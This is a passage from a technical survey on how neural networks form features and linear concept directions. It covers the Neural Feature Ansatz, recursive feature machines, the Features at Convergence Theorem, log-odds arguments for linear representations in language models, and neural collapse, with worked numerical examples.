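Take a predictor $f$ with one output. Its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate at the point $x$. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, over the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the matrix

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

For a vector $z$ of length 1, $z^{\top}Gz$ is the average of $(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot z)^2$, so it measures how strongly the output responds to small movements along $z$. The eigenvectors of $G$ are perpendicular directions that $G$ only rescales, and the top eigenvector is the direction of greatest average response. For a predictor with several outputs, $G$ is the sum of the matrices for the individual outputs.

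If $f(x)=g(\beta\cdot x)$, every gradient is a multiple of $\beta$, so $\beta$ is the only direction in $G$. This holds even for $(\beta\cdot x)^2-1$, the target on which the first gradient step made little progress. Its slope along $\beta$ is positive for some inputs and negative for others, but $G$ averages the squared slopes, which can't cancel. For the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, the gradient is $(x_2x_3,\,x_1x_3,\,x_1x_2,\,0,\dots)$, and $G$ has ones in the first three diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else. The AGOP therefore identifies exactly the relevant bits, but only once $f$ has learned the parity.

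The stretching has a matrix of its own. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns a movement $z$ of its input into $Wz$, whose squared length is $z^{\top}W^{\top}Wz$. Radhakrishnan and his co-authors conjectured that this matrix $W^{\top}W$, the Gram matrix of the weights, is proportional to a power of the AGOP:

$$W^{\top}W\propto G^{s},$$

where $G$ is now the AGOP of the rest of the network with respect to the layer's input. They called this the Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer, which people adopt because it fits and hope to derive later.) The original statement has $s=1$, while later work often uses $s=1/2$. Suppose the output responds four times as strongly along one direction as along another, so that the eigenvalues of $G$ differ by a factor of 16. With $s=1$, the layer stretches the more important direction four times as much as the other, and with $s=1/2$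 twice as much.

### Evidence from trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every number from the layer before, to detect attributes in CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. In the first layer, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The matrices' top eigenvectors, which can be displayed as images because each entry belongs to a pixel, looked the same.

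For deeper layers, they trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 small tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted every layer's initial weights before computing the Gram matrix, so the experiment tests whether the change in the weights follows the AGOP. In a lazy network, where the weights change little, the ansatz could hold for the change while failing badly for the weights themselves. The correlation was higher in narrower networks and in networks that started near zero, where theorists expect rich training.

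The AGOP also showed what some networks relied on. One network recognized lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and his co-authors replaced the lips in all the test images with one person's lips, accuracy fell by 3.66 points, compared with 27.22 points when they replaced the region around the eyes. This is good evidence that the AGOP is a useful diagnostic, but it's weaker evidence for the ansatz, because the AGOP measures the output's sensitivity by definition, whatever the weights are.

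In another experiment, the training set contained 500 airplanes and 53 trucks, and a small star in the corner of each image indicated its class. The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, while its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the first layer gave more and more weight to the star's pixels. In this case, that reweighting moved the network from memorizing to generalizing, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

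A later version of the work, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (*Science*, 2024), extended the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformer language models. The AGOP may also help explain neural collapse, in which all the examples of one class end up at almost the same point in a classifier's last layers. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which feature learning through the AGOP produces this collapse. Collapse makes the trained classes very easy to read linearly, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for a concept for which the network has no training labels. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, Belkin claims only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks attend selectively to what matters.

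### How much of the match is built in

The two sides of the ansatz aren't independent quantities. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input on example $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weighted sums $Wh_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $W^{\top}g_i$, and therefore

$$G=W^{\top}KW,\qquad K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^{\top}.$$

Because $W$ appears on both sides, the two sides must be somewhat similar. If $K$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz would hold exactly with $s=1$, regardless of how the weights were produced.

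Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much this matters. They trained a network on the target $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+x_4x_5+x_5x_1$, with irrelevant inputs added, and got a correlation of 0.93. When they replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. Training had clearly produced some alignment between $W$ and $K$, but a sensible baseline for these correlations is well above zero, and the main results would be easier to interpret if a baseline were reported with each.

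One of the original theorems shows that, in ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs and random, extremely wide later layers, the first layer's Gram matrix is proportional to the expected AGOP. The theorem places no condition on the first layer's weights, so it also holds for untrained weights and can't by itself be evidence about learning.

The real alignment has a fairly simple source. With a squared-error loss, one gradient step changes $W$ by

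$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i e_i\,g_ih_i^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_i$ is the amount by which the output falls short on example $i$. Every column of this update is a combination of the vectors $g_i$, and those are the vectors that $K$ averages. The update therefore tends to be large where $K$ is large. With a single training example and weights that start at zero, the match is perfect: $W$ always has the form $bh^{\top}$ for some vector $b$, and both $W^{\top}W$ and $G$ are multiples of $hh^{\top}$. Radhakrishnan and his co-authors proved this case in their first paper.

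With many examples the match is only approximate. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that the match emerges at the start of training in certain high-dimensional settings. They also repeated their measurements using the change in the weights, $W-W_0$, instead of $W$. This centred correlation came close to its maximum of 1 early in training and was consistently higher than the ordinary one, especially in the deeper layers of an image network and of a small GPT-type model trained on Shakespeare. The ordinary correlation caught up only as the learned part of the weights outgrew the random part.

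This suggests that the ansatz is a by-product of gradient descent in rich training. Gradient descent never computes an AGOP. The case for calling the AGOP a mechanism would be stronger if imposing the ansatz by hand were enough to build good features.

### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and his co-authors designed an algorithm that does impose it. The recursive feature machine, or RFM, starts from a kernel method, which can't learn features at all, and adds the AGOP:

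1. Set a matrix $M$ to the identity. Choose a kernel that measures distance through $M$, such as $K_M(x,z)=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac1c\sqrt{(x-z)^{\top}M(x-z)}\big)$, where $c$ is a constant.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of training inputs, and solve $(K_M(X,X)+n\lambda I)\,\alpha=y$ for the coefficients $\alpha$. The penalty $\lambda$ may be zero.
3. Take $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK_M(x,x_i)$ as the current predictor.
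4. Compute the AGOP of $f$ over the training inputs.
5. Replace $M$ with the AGOP, raised to the chosen power $s$.
6. Go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of rounds return the last predictor and $M$.

When two inputs differ along a direction where $M$ is large, the kernel treats them as far apart, and the next predictor can easily distinguish them. The predictor barely depends on directions where $M$ is close to zero. Using $M$ this way is equivalent to multiplying all the inputs by the square root of $M$ and then using an ordinary kernel, so $M$ has the same role as $W^{\top}W$ in a network's first layer.

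The reweighting makes a large difference on sparse parities, where a fixed kernel needs over 17,000 examples to do well on every choice of three bits out of 50. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained RFMs on parities of this size with 5,000 examples. The RFMs learned the task, with $M$ concentrated on the three relevant bits.

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) explains, for a class of targets that depend on only a few directions, how the procedure can get started even though its first predictor comes from a fixed kernel and is bound to be poor. The first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but its AGOP already picks out the relevant directions. The update then amplifies these and leaves the perpendicular ones essentially unchanged.

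RFMs also reproduce some behaviour that people had thought peculiar to neural networks. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained them to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 61. The predictor fitted the training examples perfectly in every round. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy was close to zero and test loss hardly changed, and then accuracy climbed sharply to 100%. Only $M$ changed steadily during those early rounds, developing blocks whose entries are constant along diagonals. Networks trained on the same task develop such blocks too. These matrices are not low-rank, so amplifying the directions the output depends on doesn't always leave only a few directions.

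On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.37% accuracy, against 83.76% for the same kernel without reweighting and 79.37% for neural networks. In 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. An RFM has no hidden layers and doesn't train weights by gradient descent, so it's hard to attribute this agreement to the built-in similarity between $W^{\top}W$ and $G$. This is the best evidence that sensitivity is informative about which features are worth building, at least in the first layer. RFMs of this kind don't build features from other features, whereas most of the interesting concepts in language models are many layers deep.

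### What repeated amplification does in the linear case

With a linear predictor, one can follow every round exactly. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, write the predictor as $Fx=ABx$, where $B$ produces the features and $A$ reads them out. Each round fits $A$ by least squares, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of its entries, and then sets

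$$B=(F^{\top}F+\epsilon I)^{1/4}.$$

The gradient of a linear predictor is the same everywhere, so its AGOP is $F^{\top}F$. The small number $\epsilon$ smooths the update and prevents any direction from vanishing. Because $B^2$ corresponds to $M$ above, the update amounts to an RFM with $s=1/2$.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that data are unlimited. The map to be learned then splits into separate modes, as in the deep linear networks of the previous section, each with a strength $\sigma$ (a singular value of the map). The algorithm never mixes the modes. If $b$ is the current weight of one mode in $B$, the penalized fit gives a predictor of strength

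$$f=\sigma\,\frac{b^2}{b^2+\lambda},\qquad\text{and the next round uses}\qquad b^2=\sqrt{f^2+\epsilon}.$$

The first round has $b=1$. For a penalty of 0.5 and negligible smoothing, modes of strength 2 and 0.2 develop as follows:

| Fit | Strong mode (σ = 2) | Weak mode (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1.333 | 0.133 |
| After 1 update | 1.455 | 0.042 |
| After 2 updates | 1.488 | 0.016 |
| After 3 updates | 1.497 | 0.006 |
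| Limit | 1.5 | almost 0 |

The initial fit is ordinary penalized regression, which shrinks both modes by a third and keeps their ratio at 10 to 1. After three updates the ratio is about 250 to 1. The weak mode gets a small weight in $B$, so using it incurs a larger penalty on $A$. The predictor then becomes less sensitive to that mode, which reduces its weight in $B$ further. Without smoothing, a nonzero limit must satisfy $f=\sigma f/(f+\lambda)$, which gives $f=\sigma-\lambda$. A mode stronger than the penalty therefore shrinks by exactly $\lambda$, and a weaker one goes to zero.

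Penalizing the sum of the singular values of $F$, a standard method for finding maps that use few directions, gives the same solution. The deep linear network in the previous section, which had no penalty, eventually learned the weak modes, whereas the linear RFM permanently discards them.

*Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) had already connected linear RFMs with this family of methods. Larger powers of the AGOP favour solutions with fewer directions. Over part of the range of powers, linear RFMs favour the same solutions as a deep linear network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights, and a larger power corresponds to a deeper network. It isn't known in general when gradient descent finds those weights.

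Cheng and colleagues also proved that, with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the algorithm stays within roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ of this ideal path in every round, even though it reuses the same data. They applied it to about a billion examples of web text, predicting a missing word from the words around it. A single update replaced random-looking neighbourhoods of words with ones that reflected the task.

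The linear case shows how amplification can turn a modest advantage into an overwhelming one. A concept that contributes strongly to the output would end up with a prominent direction, while one that contributes little could end up with no direction at all. The exact calculation doesn't extend to nonlinear predictors, whose gradients vary with the input.

### An exact identity at convergence

Boix-Adsera and colleagues set out to replace the ansatz with something provable. Their starting point is weight decay, a common part of training that pulls weights towards zero by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ without this term. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is zero:

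$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial(Wh_i)}\,h_i^{\top}=0.$$

Now multiply from the left by $W^{\top}$. By the chain rule, $W^{\top}$ turns the gradient with respect to $Wh_i$ into the gradient with respect to $h_i$, written $\nabla_h\ell_i$, and so

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^{\top}.$$

This result, the Features at Convergence Theorem, holds for any weight matrix that multiplies the activations, in any architecture, and has no exponent to adjust. The AGOP uses the product of each output gradient with itself, whereas the theorem uses the product of each *loss* gradient with the activation. How much a layer stretches a direction therefore depends on the activations and on where error remains, as well as on the output's sensitivity.

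In five-layer networks trained to convergence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the theorem's matrix generally matched $W^{\top}W$ better than the AGOP did. But its correlation with $W^{\top}W$ was low for most of training and then rose sharply. That limits the theorem's use for language models, whose training usually stops while the loss is still falling. The theorem also, in a sense, explains less than it seems to, because it is a rearranged condition for a minimum (Boix-Adsera and colleagues call it a "straightforward modification"), and every minimum satisfies it, including those with useless features.

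It does help explain why the ansatz so often works. For a common class of kernels, both the AGOP and a version of the theorem's matrix are sums of the same terms over pairs of training inputs. The terms are weighted differently in each sum, but both sets of weights measure how similar the two inputs are. In modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost proportional, with a straight line accounting for 98.7% of the variance. The ansatz can fail where the weights differ.

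Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which the predicted match between the AGOP and $W^{\top}W$ fails almost completely. Each input consists of four numbers, and the target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. All but about one in 100,000 inputs are exactly $(1,1,0,0)$, and the rest have entries drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. At $(1,1,0,0)$ the output responds only to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so these dominate the AGOP. But to get the rare inputs right, the network must also compute $x_3x_4$, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, and most of its weights are used for that term. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and $W^{\top}W$ was below 0.07, while the similarity between the theorem's matrix and $W^{\top}W$ reached 0.994.

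The data are artificial, but the result seems to apply more generally. An average over the data understates the importance of anything that matters a great deal only on rare inputs, and text contains many such inputs. For example, a model might need large weights to handle an uncommon language, even if that language barely affects the AGOP over ordinary web pages.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used the theorem to build a rival algorithm, replacing the AGOP in step 5 of the RFM with their matrix. They compared the two versions on 120 of the tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.2% for the theorem-based version, 85.1% for the ansatz-based one and 83.7% for the fixed kernel. Both versions also learned sparse parities and modular addition, though their matrices for modular addition were visibly different. These results show that reweighting the inputs helps, but the success of RFMs is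 only weak evidence that the AGOP is the right rule for doing it.

### Depth and idle neurons

Another difficulty is that the exponent depends on depth. If each of the $L$ layers in a linear network stretches a certain direction by a factor $w$, the slope of the output along that direction is $w^L$, so the AGOP's eigenvalue is $w^{2L}$. The eigenvalue of the first layer's Gram matrix is $w^2$, which is the AGOP's eigenvalue to the power $1/L$. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this relation holds throughout training if the layers start out balanced in the corresponding matrix sense. If they don't, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had derived the same dependence on depth in their paper on linear RFMs, with a different exponent for each layer.

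The amplification in any one layer can be mild. If the output is four times as sensitive to one direction as to another, the first layer of a two-layer linear network stretches that direction twice as much as the other, but the first layer of a five-layer network stretches it only about 1.3 times as much. No single exponent $s$ fits all depths, and if researchers choose $s$ after seeing the weights, the ansatz becomes harder to refute.

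Tansley and colleagues give a nonlinear example small enough to check by hand. The target is $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly, one for each coordinate, and the Gram matrix is the identity. The gradient is $(1,1)$ in one quadrant, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in two others and zero in the last, so

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

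The output is more sensitive along the diagonal $(1,1)$ than across it, but the layer stretches all directions equally. No power of $G$ is a multiple of the identity, so the ansatz fails for every $s$.

Adding a third neuron with input weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold. The Gram matrix becomes proportional to $G$, although the new neuron contributes nothing to the output. The ansatz can therefore hold for one network and fail for another that computes the same function. With weight decay, the new neuron's weights would shrink toward zero and the ansatz would fail again.

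This failure is small by the usual measure, cosine similarity. The similarity between the identity and $G$ is 0.89, and it rises to 0.97 with $s=1/2$, even though the ansatz implies a preferred direction that the layer doesn't have. In one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments, with five linear layers, the similarity was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. High similarities are much harder to reach by chance in the CelebA networks, whose matrices have 27,648 rows, but even there they can hide errors in directions that contribute little to the total.

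Sensitivity to small movements is also an imperfect measure of what an output depends on. Tansley and colleagues compare $x_2$ with $x_2+\tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1)$. For large $n$ the two functions are almost equal everywhere, but the second has tiny, steep ripples that make $x_1$ dominate its AGOP. The AGOP can also miss a direction that the output depends on. If a network applies a hard threshold to the sum $h_1+h_2$ in the four-shapes example, its output depends entirely on shape, but the AGOP is zero because the slope is zero at all four points.

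### From a network's own gradients to a concept's

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use RFMs to find concept directions in language models. They collect prompts that do or don't involve a concept, sometimes as few as 64, and record each layer's activation at the last token. For each layer, they fit an RFM that predicts the label from the activation. They use the top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP as the concept vector, and steer the language model by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations.

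It would be natural to take this as an application of the ansatz, with the AGOP revealing which directions the model itself has amplified. But the gradients in the two cases belong to different functions:

| | Neural Feature Ansatz | RFM fitted to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Function whose gradient counts | the network's own later layers | a new kernel predictor |
| What that function predicts | the network's output | a label that a researcher supplied |
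| What $M$ or $G$ is compared with | the layer's weights | nothing in the network |

If a concept's label depends on a few directions in activation space, we have good reason to expect the AGOP of a fitted kernel to find them. Beaglehole et al. point out that an RFM can also handle a concept that depends nonlinearly on the activations or spreads over several directions, which an ordinary linear probe can't. Neither point requires the ansatz to be true of the language model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* accordingly treats RFM as one of five interchangeable ways to extract a concept vector, alongside differences of means, principal components and two kinds of regression.

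A large weight in an RFM doesn't show that the network uses that direction. Like the probe in the opening section, an RFM could read the XOR of "square" and "red" from a coordinate that has no effect on later layers, and give that coordinate a large weight even though the network's own AGOP would be zero along it. Successful steering can show that the model responds to a direction, but not that training amplified the direction because the output was sensitive to it.

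One could test the connection directly by computing the AGOP of the language model's own output and checking whether the RFM's concept vector ranks high in it, and whether the next weight matrices stretch that vector more than other vectors. Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy, which uses the model's own loss, comes close to the first check. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because the AGOP of a language model adds up the sensitivities of the scores for every token in the vocabulary, and its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another. For a layer with 4,000 neurons, the AGOP has at most 4,000 such eigenvectors, so if the layer represents more concepts than that, along overlapping directions, most concepts can't have an eigenvector to themselves.

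Even if the ansatz held exactly, it would not guarantee that concepts are represented linearly. $G$ is a matrix, so it summarizes any dependence in terms of directions, even when the dependence is nonlinear. In the four-shapes layer with two neurons, the function $h_2^2/2-1$ equals 1 when exactly one of "square" and "red" is true and −1 otherwise. Its AGOP contains only one direction, the $h_2$ axis. But no linear read-out of this layer can compute the XOR, and steering along the axis doesn't work consistently either, since adding 2 to $h_2$ changes a red square from "no" to "yes" but a red circle from "yes" to "no". Amplifying this direction by any amount would not make the concept linear.

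## The view that predicting the next word makes concepts linear

The output step of a language model can force a concept into linear form, which amplification cannot do. This step scores every possible next word with one matrix multiplication, so any distinction the model expresses in its choice of next word must already be linear in the last layer. Several groups argue that concept directions come mainly from this requirement, combined with training on next-word prediction.

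### Log-odds in the last layer

The argument starts from the formula behind Park and colleagues' reading direction. With $\lambda(x)$ for the last activation and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of word $y$, the log-odds between any two words are

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose the last layer has two neurons and the vocabulary has four words. One context does not specify a ruler's sex and has the activation (0, −2). Another is about a woman and has the activation (1.5, −2).

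| Word | Unembedding | Probability, sex open | Probability, about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0.491 | 0.047 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 0.491 | 0.935 |
| roi | (0, 2) | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| reine | (2, 2) | 0.009 | 0.017 |

The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise from 0 to 3, or from even odds to about 20 to 1. The log-odds of "reine" over "roi" also rise by 3, although both French words remain unlikely. If mentioning a woman raises these log-odds by 3 in every context, the weighted sum with weights (2, 0) must also rise by 3 every time, whatever happens to the second neuron. The last layer therefore represents the change linearly. A single threshold on that sum will separate contexts that mention a woman from those that don't only if nothing else changes the same log-odds by more than about 3.

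The formula holds for any distinction between two words, however complicated the computation behind it. If the question in a prompt is whether exactly one of "square" and "red" is true of an object, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are a weighted sum of the entries of the last activation. This XOR is therefore linear in the last activation, even if it wasn't linear in any earlier layer.

A probe usually reads the activation at the end of a text, with no question attached. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which this works too. Suppose that appending the question "Is the text in French?" changes the activation from $\lambda(x)$ to $A\lambda(x)+a$, up to differences that don't affect the answer, with the same matrix $A$ and vector $a$ for every text. The log-odds of "yes" after the question are then a weighted sum of the activation before it,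 with weights $A^{\top}(\gamma(\text{yes})-\gamma(\text{no}))$, plus a constant. But the training objective doesn't guarantee that the question has this effect, since the network could compute the answer non-linearly while processing the question.

Shared directions need a further regularity. Marconato and colleagues prove that two unembedding differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the two pairs' log-odds are proportional in every context. If the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are always $\beta$ times those of "woman" over "man", then the vector

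$$\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})-\beta\big(\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})\big)$$

is perpendicular to every activation. If the activations span the whole space, this vector must be zero. Real text satisfies the condition only roughly. A page about beekeeping makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without doing the same for "woman" relative to "man", so a model that predicts such pages well can't have exactly parallel differences.

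### Latent concepts and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive parallel differences from a simple model of text. It makes four assumptions:

- Behind the text are $m$ yes-or-no concepts, which may depend on one another.
- Each combination of concepts has a token of its own, so a token reveals the value of every concept.
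- A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not sex. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.
- The language model is a lookup table with one adjustable vector for each kind of context and one for each token. It predicts with a softmax and trains on cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-word prediction.

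With three concepts there are 8 tokens and 27 kinds of context, because each concept can be on, off or open.

Their first theorem uses the log-odds between two tokens that differ in only one concept. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the tokens' unembeddings, where $c$ stands for the values of the other concepts. Suppose the log-odds equal the same number $k$ for every $c$ and in every context $x$ that does not determine the concept's value, as they do when all the concepts are independent. Then $\lambda(x)\cdot\Delta_c=k$ in these contexts, and subtracting the equation for another combination $c'$ gives $\lambda(x)\cdot(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'})=0$. All the differences $\Delta_c$ therefore have the same projection onto the space spanned by the vectors $\lambda(x)$ for these contexts.

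This theorem leaves out contexts that determine the concept, such as "She is the", which are the ones a probe would read it from. For a concept with even odds, $k$ is zero, so the shared vector is also zero and has no direction. Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict to require matching log-odds in every context.

Their second argument is about the omitted contexts. If a context settles a concept as "on", every token with the concept "off" should have probability zero. A softmax can only approach zero, by making the log-odds ever larger. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$ be the activations for a context that settles only this concept, as on and as off. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem as the loss

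$$\sum_c\Big(e^{-\Delta_c\cdot\lambda_1}+e^{\Delta_c\cdot\lambda_0}\Big).$$

Gradient descent moves every $\Delta_c$ along combinations of the same two vectors, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$. The differences grow without limit, so their random starting values matter less and less, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between any two differences approaches 1. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to favour one solution among many equally good ones.

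The convergence can be very slow. Suppose $\lambda_1=(1,0,0)$ and $\lambda_0=(-1,0,0)$, and two differences start at $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. After time $t$ of continuous gradient descent, both have first coordinate $a=\ln(2t+1)$ and their other coordinates are unchanged, so their cosine similarity is $a^2/(a^2+1)$. This reaches 0.90 at about $t=10$ but 0.99 only at about $t=11{,}000$.

If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ also aligns with the differences. The reading and steering directions then coincide under the ordinary inner product, without the special one Park and colleagues needed. A related theorem explains why unrelated concepts tend to be perpendicular. If learning whether the text is French doesn't change the odds of "female", the resulting change in the activation must be perpendicular to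 the unembedding difference for "female".

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of three to seven concepts and trained the lookup model on all kinds of context. The average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was 0.97 to 1.00 for tokens and 0.97 to 0.99 for contexts. Matching log-odds can't explain this result because the concepts were not independent, so it favours the argument from gradient descent. The vectors had only as many dimensions as there were concepts, which may have encouraged linearity, but the concepts were still linear, though less strongly, when the vectors had even fewer dimensions.

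The mix of contexts mattered more. In one run with three concepts, every context determined the first two but not the third. The tokens then formed four clusters, and the direction for the second concept depended on the value of the first. Separating the two concepts required contexts that determine one but not the other. In this model, then, linear structure depends on which concepts the contexts leave undetermined as well as on the loss. How often such contexts occur in real text is an empirical question.

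Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2, a 2023 model. They averaged the difference in the last activation between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, then compared this average with 27 directions from the unembedding matrix. The French–Spanish direction matched best, followed by those for other language pairs, but no cosine in their chart exceeds about 0.35. The ranking supports the theory, but the alignment is much weaker than the near-perfect alignment in the simulations.

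### What equally good predictors must share

Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different activations, even if they make the same predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the last layers of two such networks can differ only by a linear map. The proof uses the log-odds again. If the models agree on every probability, they agree on the log-odds of every pair of words. For a layer with $M$ neurons, pick $M$ pairs and put their unembedding differences into the columns of a matrix, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then

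$$L'^{\top}\lambda'(x)=L^{\top}\lambda(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}\lambda(x).$$

The last step requires both matrices to be invertible, meaning that no difference in the set is a combination of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. In the two-neuron example, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king" determine both coordinates of the activation. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in its last layer, so there are plenty of pairs to choose from.

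Such a map preserves linear read-outs. If a weighted sum shows that a text is French in one model, another weighted sum gives exactly the same number in the other. The map also keeps parallel vectors parallel, but it can change lengths and angles, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same concepts to be perpendicular in both models.

Marconato and colleagues dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different numbers of neurons. The linear map then connects only the parts of the activations that affect predictions, and the rest can be distorted arbitrarily. They proved that if a linear property depends only on the parts that affect predictions, either all models with a given next-word distribution have it or none does. These properties include the condition on appended questions and the probes that follow from it.

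The theorem explains why linear structure would be shared, but not why it exists. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the unembedding differences between random strings of characters could be parallel as well, if the strings' probabilities had the right symmetry. Linearity becomes a property of the distribution that the models have learned, and the reasons for it have to come from the text or from the limits on what a network can learn. (*I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper from 2025, asks the more ambitious question of whether next-token prediction can recover the latent concepts behind the text, and again relies on a diversity condition.)

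Something besides prediction also seems to contribute to this linearity. Researchers often find parallel differences by plotting activations along their directions of greatest variance. The theorem permits large distortions in the part of the activations that doesn't affect predictions. Such distortions would spoil these plots, yet the parallels are clearly visible. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour solutions with less distortion.

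All of this assumes that the two models' distributions are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that models with nearly identical distributions can have last layers that are almost completely unrelated linearly. They constructed pairs of models whose last layers had a mean correlation of 0.001 or less, even after the best linear matching. They then lengthened the unembedding vectors step by step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are in the same units as the training loss, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation didn't change.

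This is because the geometry depends on every word, including improbable ones that hardly affect the loss. Lowering a word's probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes the divergence by less than 0.00001 but changes the word's log-odds by 6.9.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last layer. Two of the classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean correlation between the two was 0.55. A two-neuron layer is an extreme case, and in a separate experiment with synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. The theorem is therefore best taken as describing an ideal that large, well-trained models may approach, though a low loss alone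 doesn't show that they have.

### Classifiers at their optimum

Results on classifiers go further, because they describe the layout that minimizes the loss. In neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020, each class shrinks to a point. These points spread out until they are equally far apart, and the output weights for each class point towards its own examples.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that neural collapse is close to optimal for modern architectures. Earlier proofs had mostly used a model that treats the last layer's activations as free variables, which critics thought too simple. Súkeník and colleagues showed that, with weight decay and equally common classes, the best solutions of the full network approach those of that simpler model as the number of layers grows.

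But collapse doesn't give concepts a shared direction. Suppose a network learns the four kinds of coloured shape from the opening section as four unrelated classes. The collapsed layout is a regular tetrahedron, with corners at

- red square: (1, 1, 1)
- red circle: (1, −1, −1)
- blue square: (−1, 1, −1)
- blue circle: (−1, −1, 1).

The second coordinate gives the shape perfectly. But the step from circle to square is (0, 2, 2) among red objects and (0, 2, −2) among blue ones. These two steps are perpendicular, so the abstraction score is 0.

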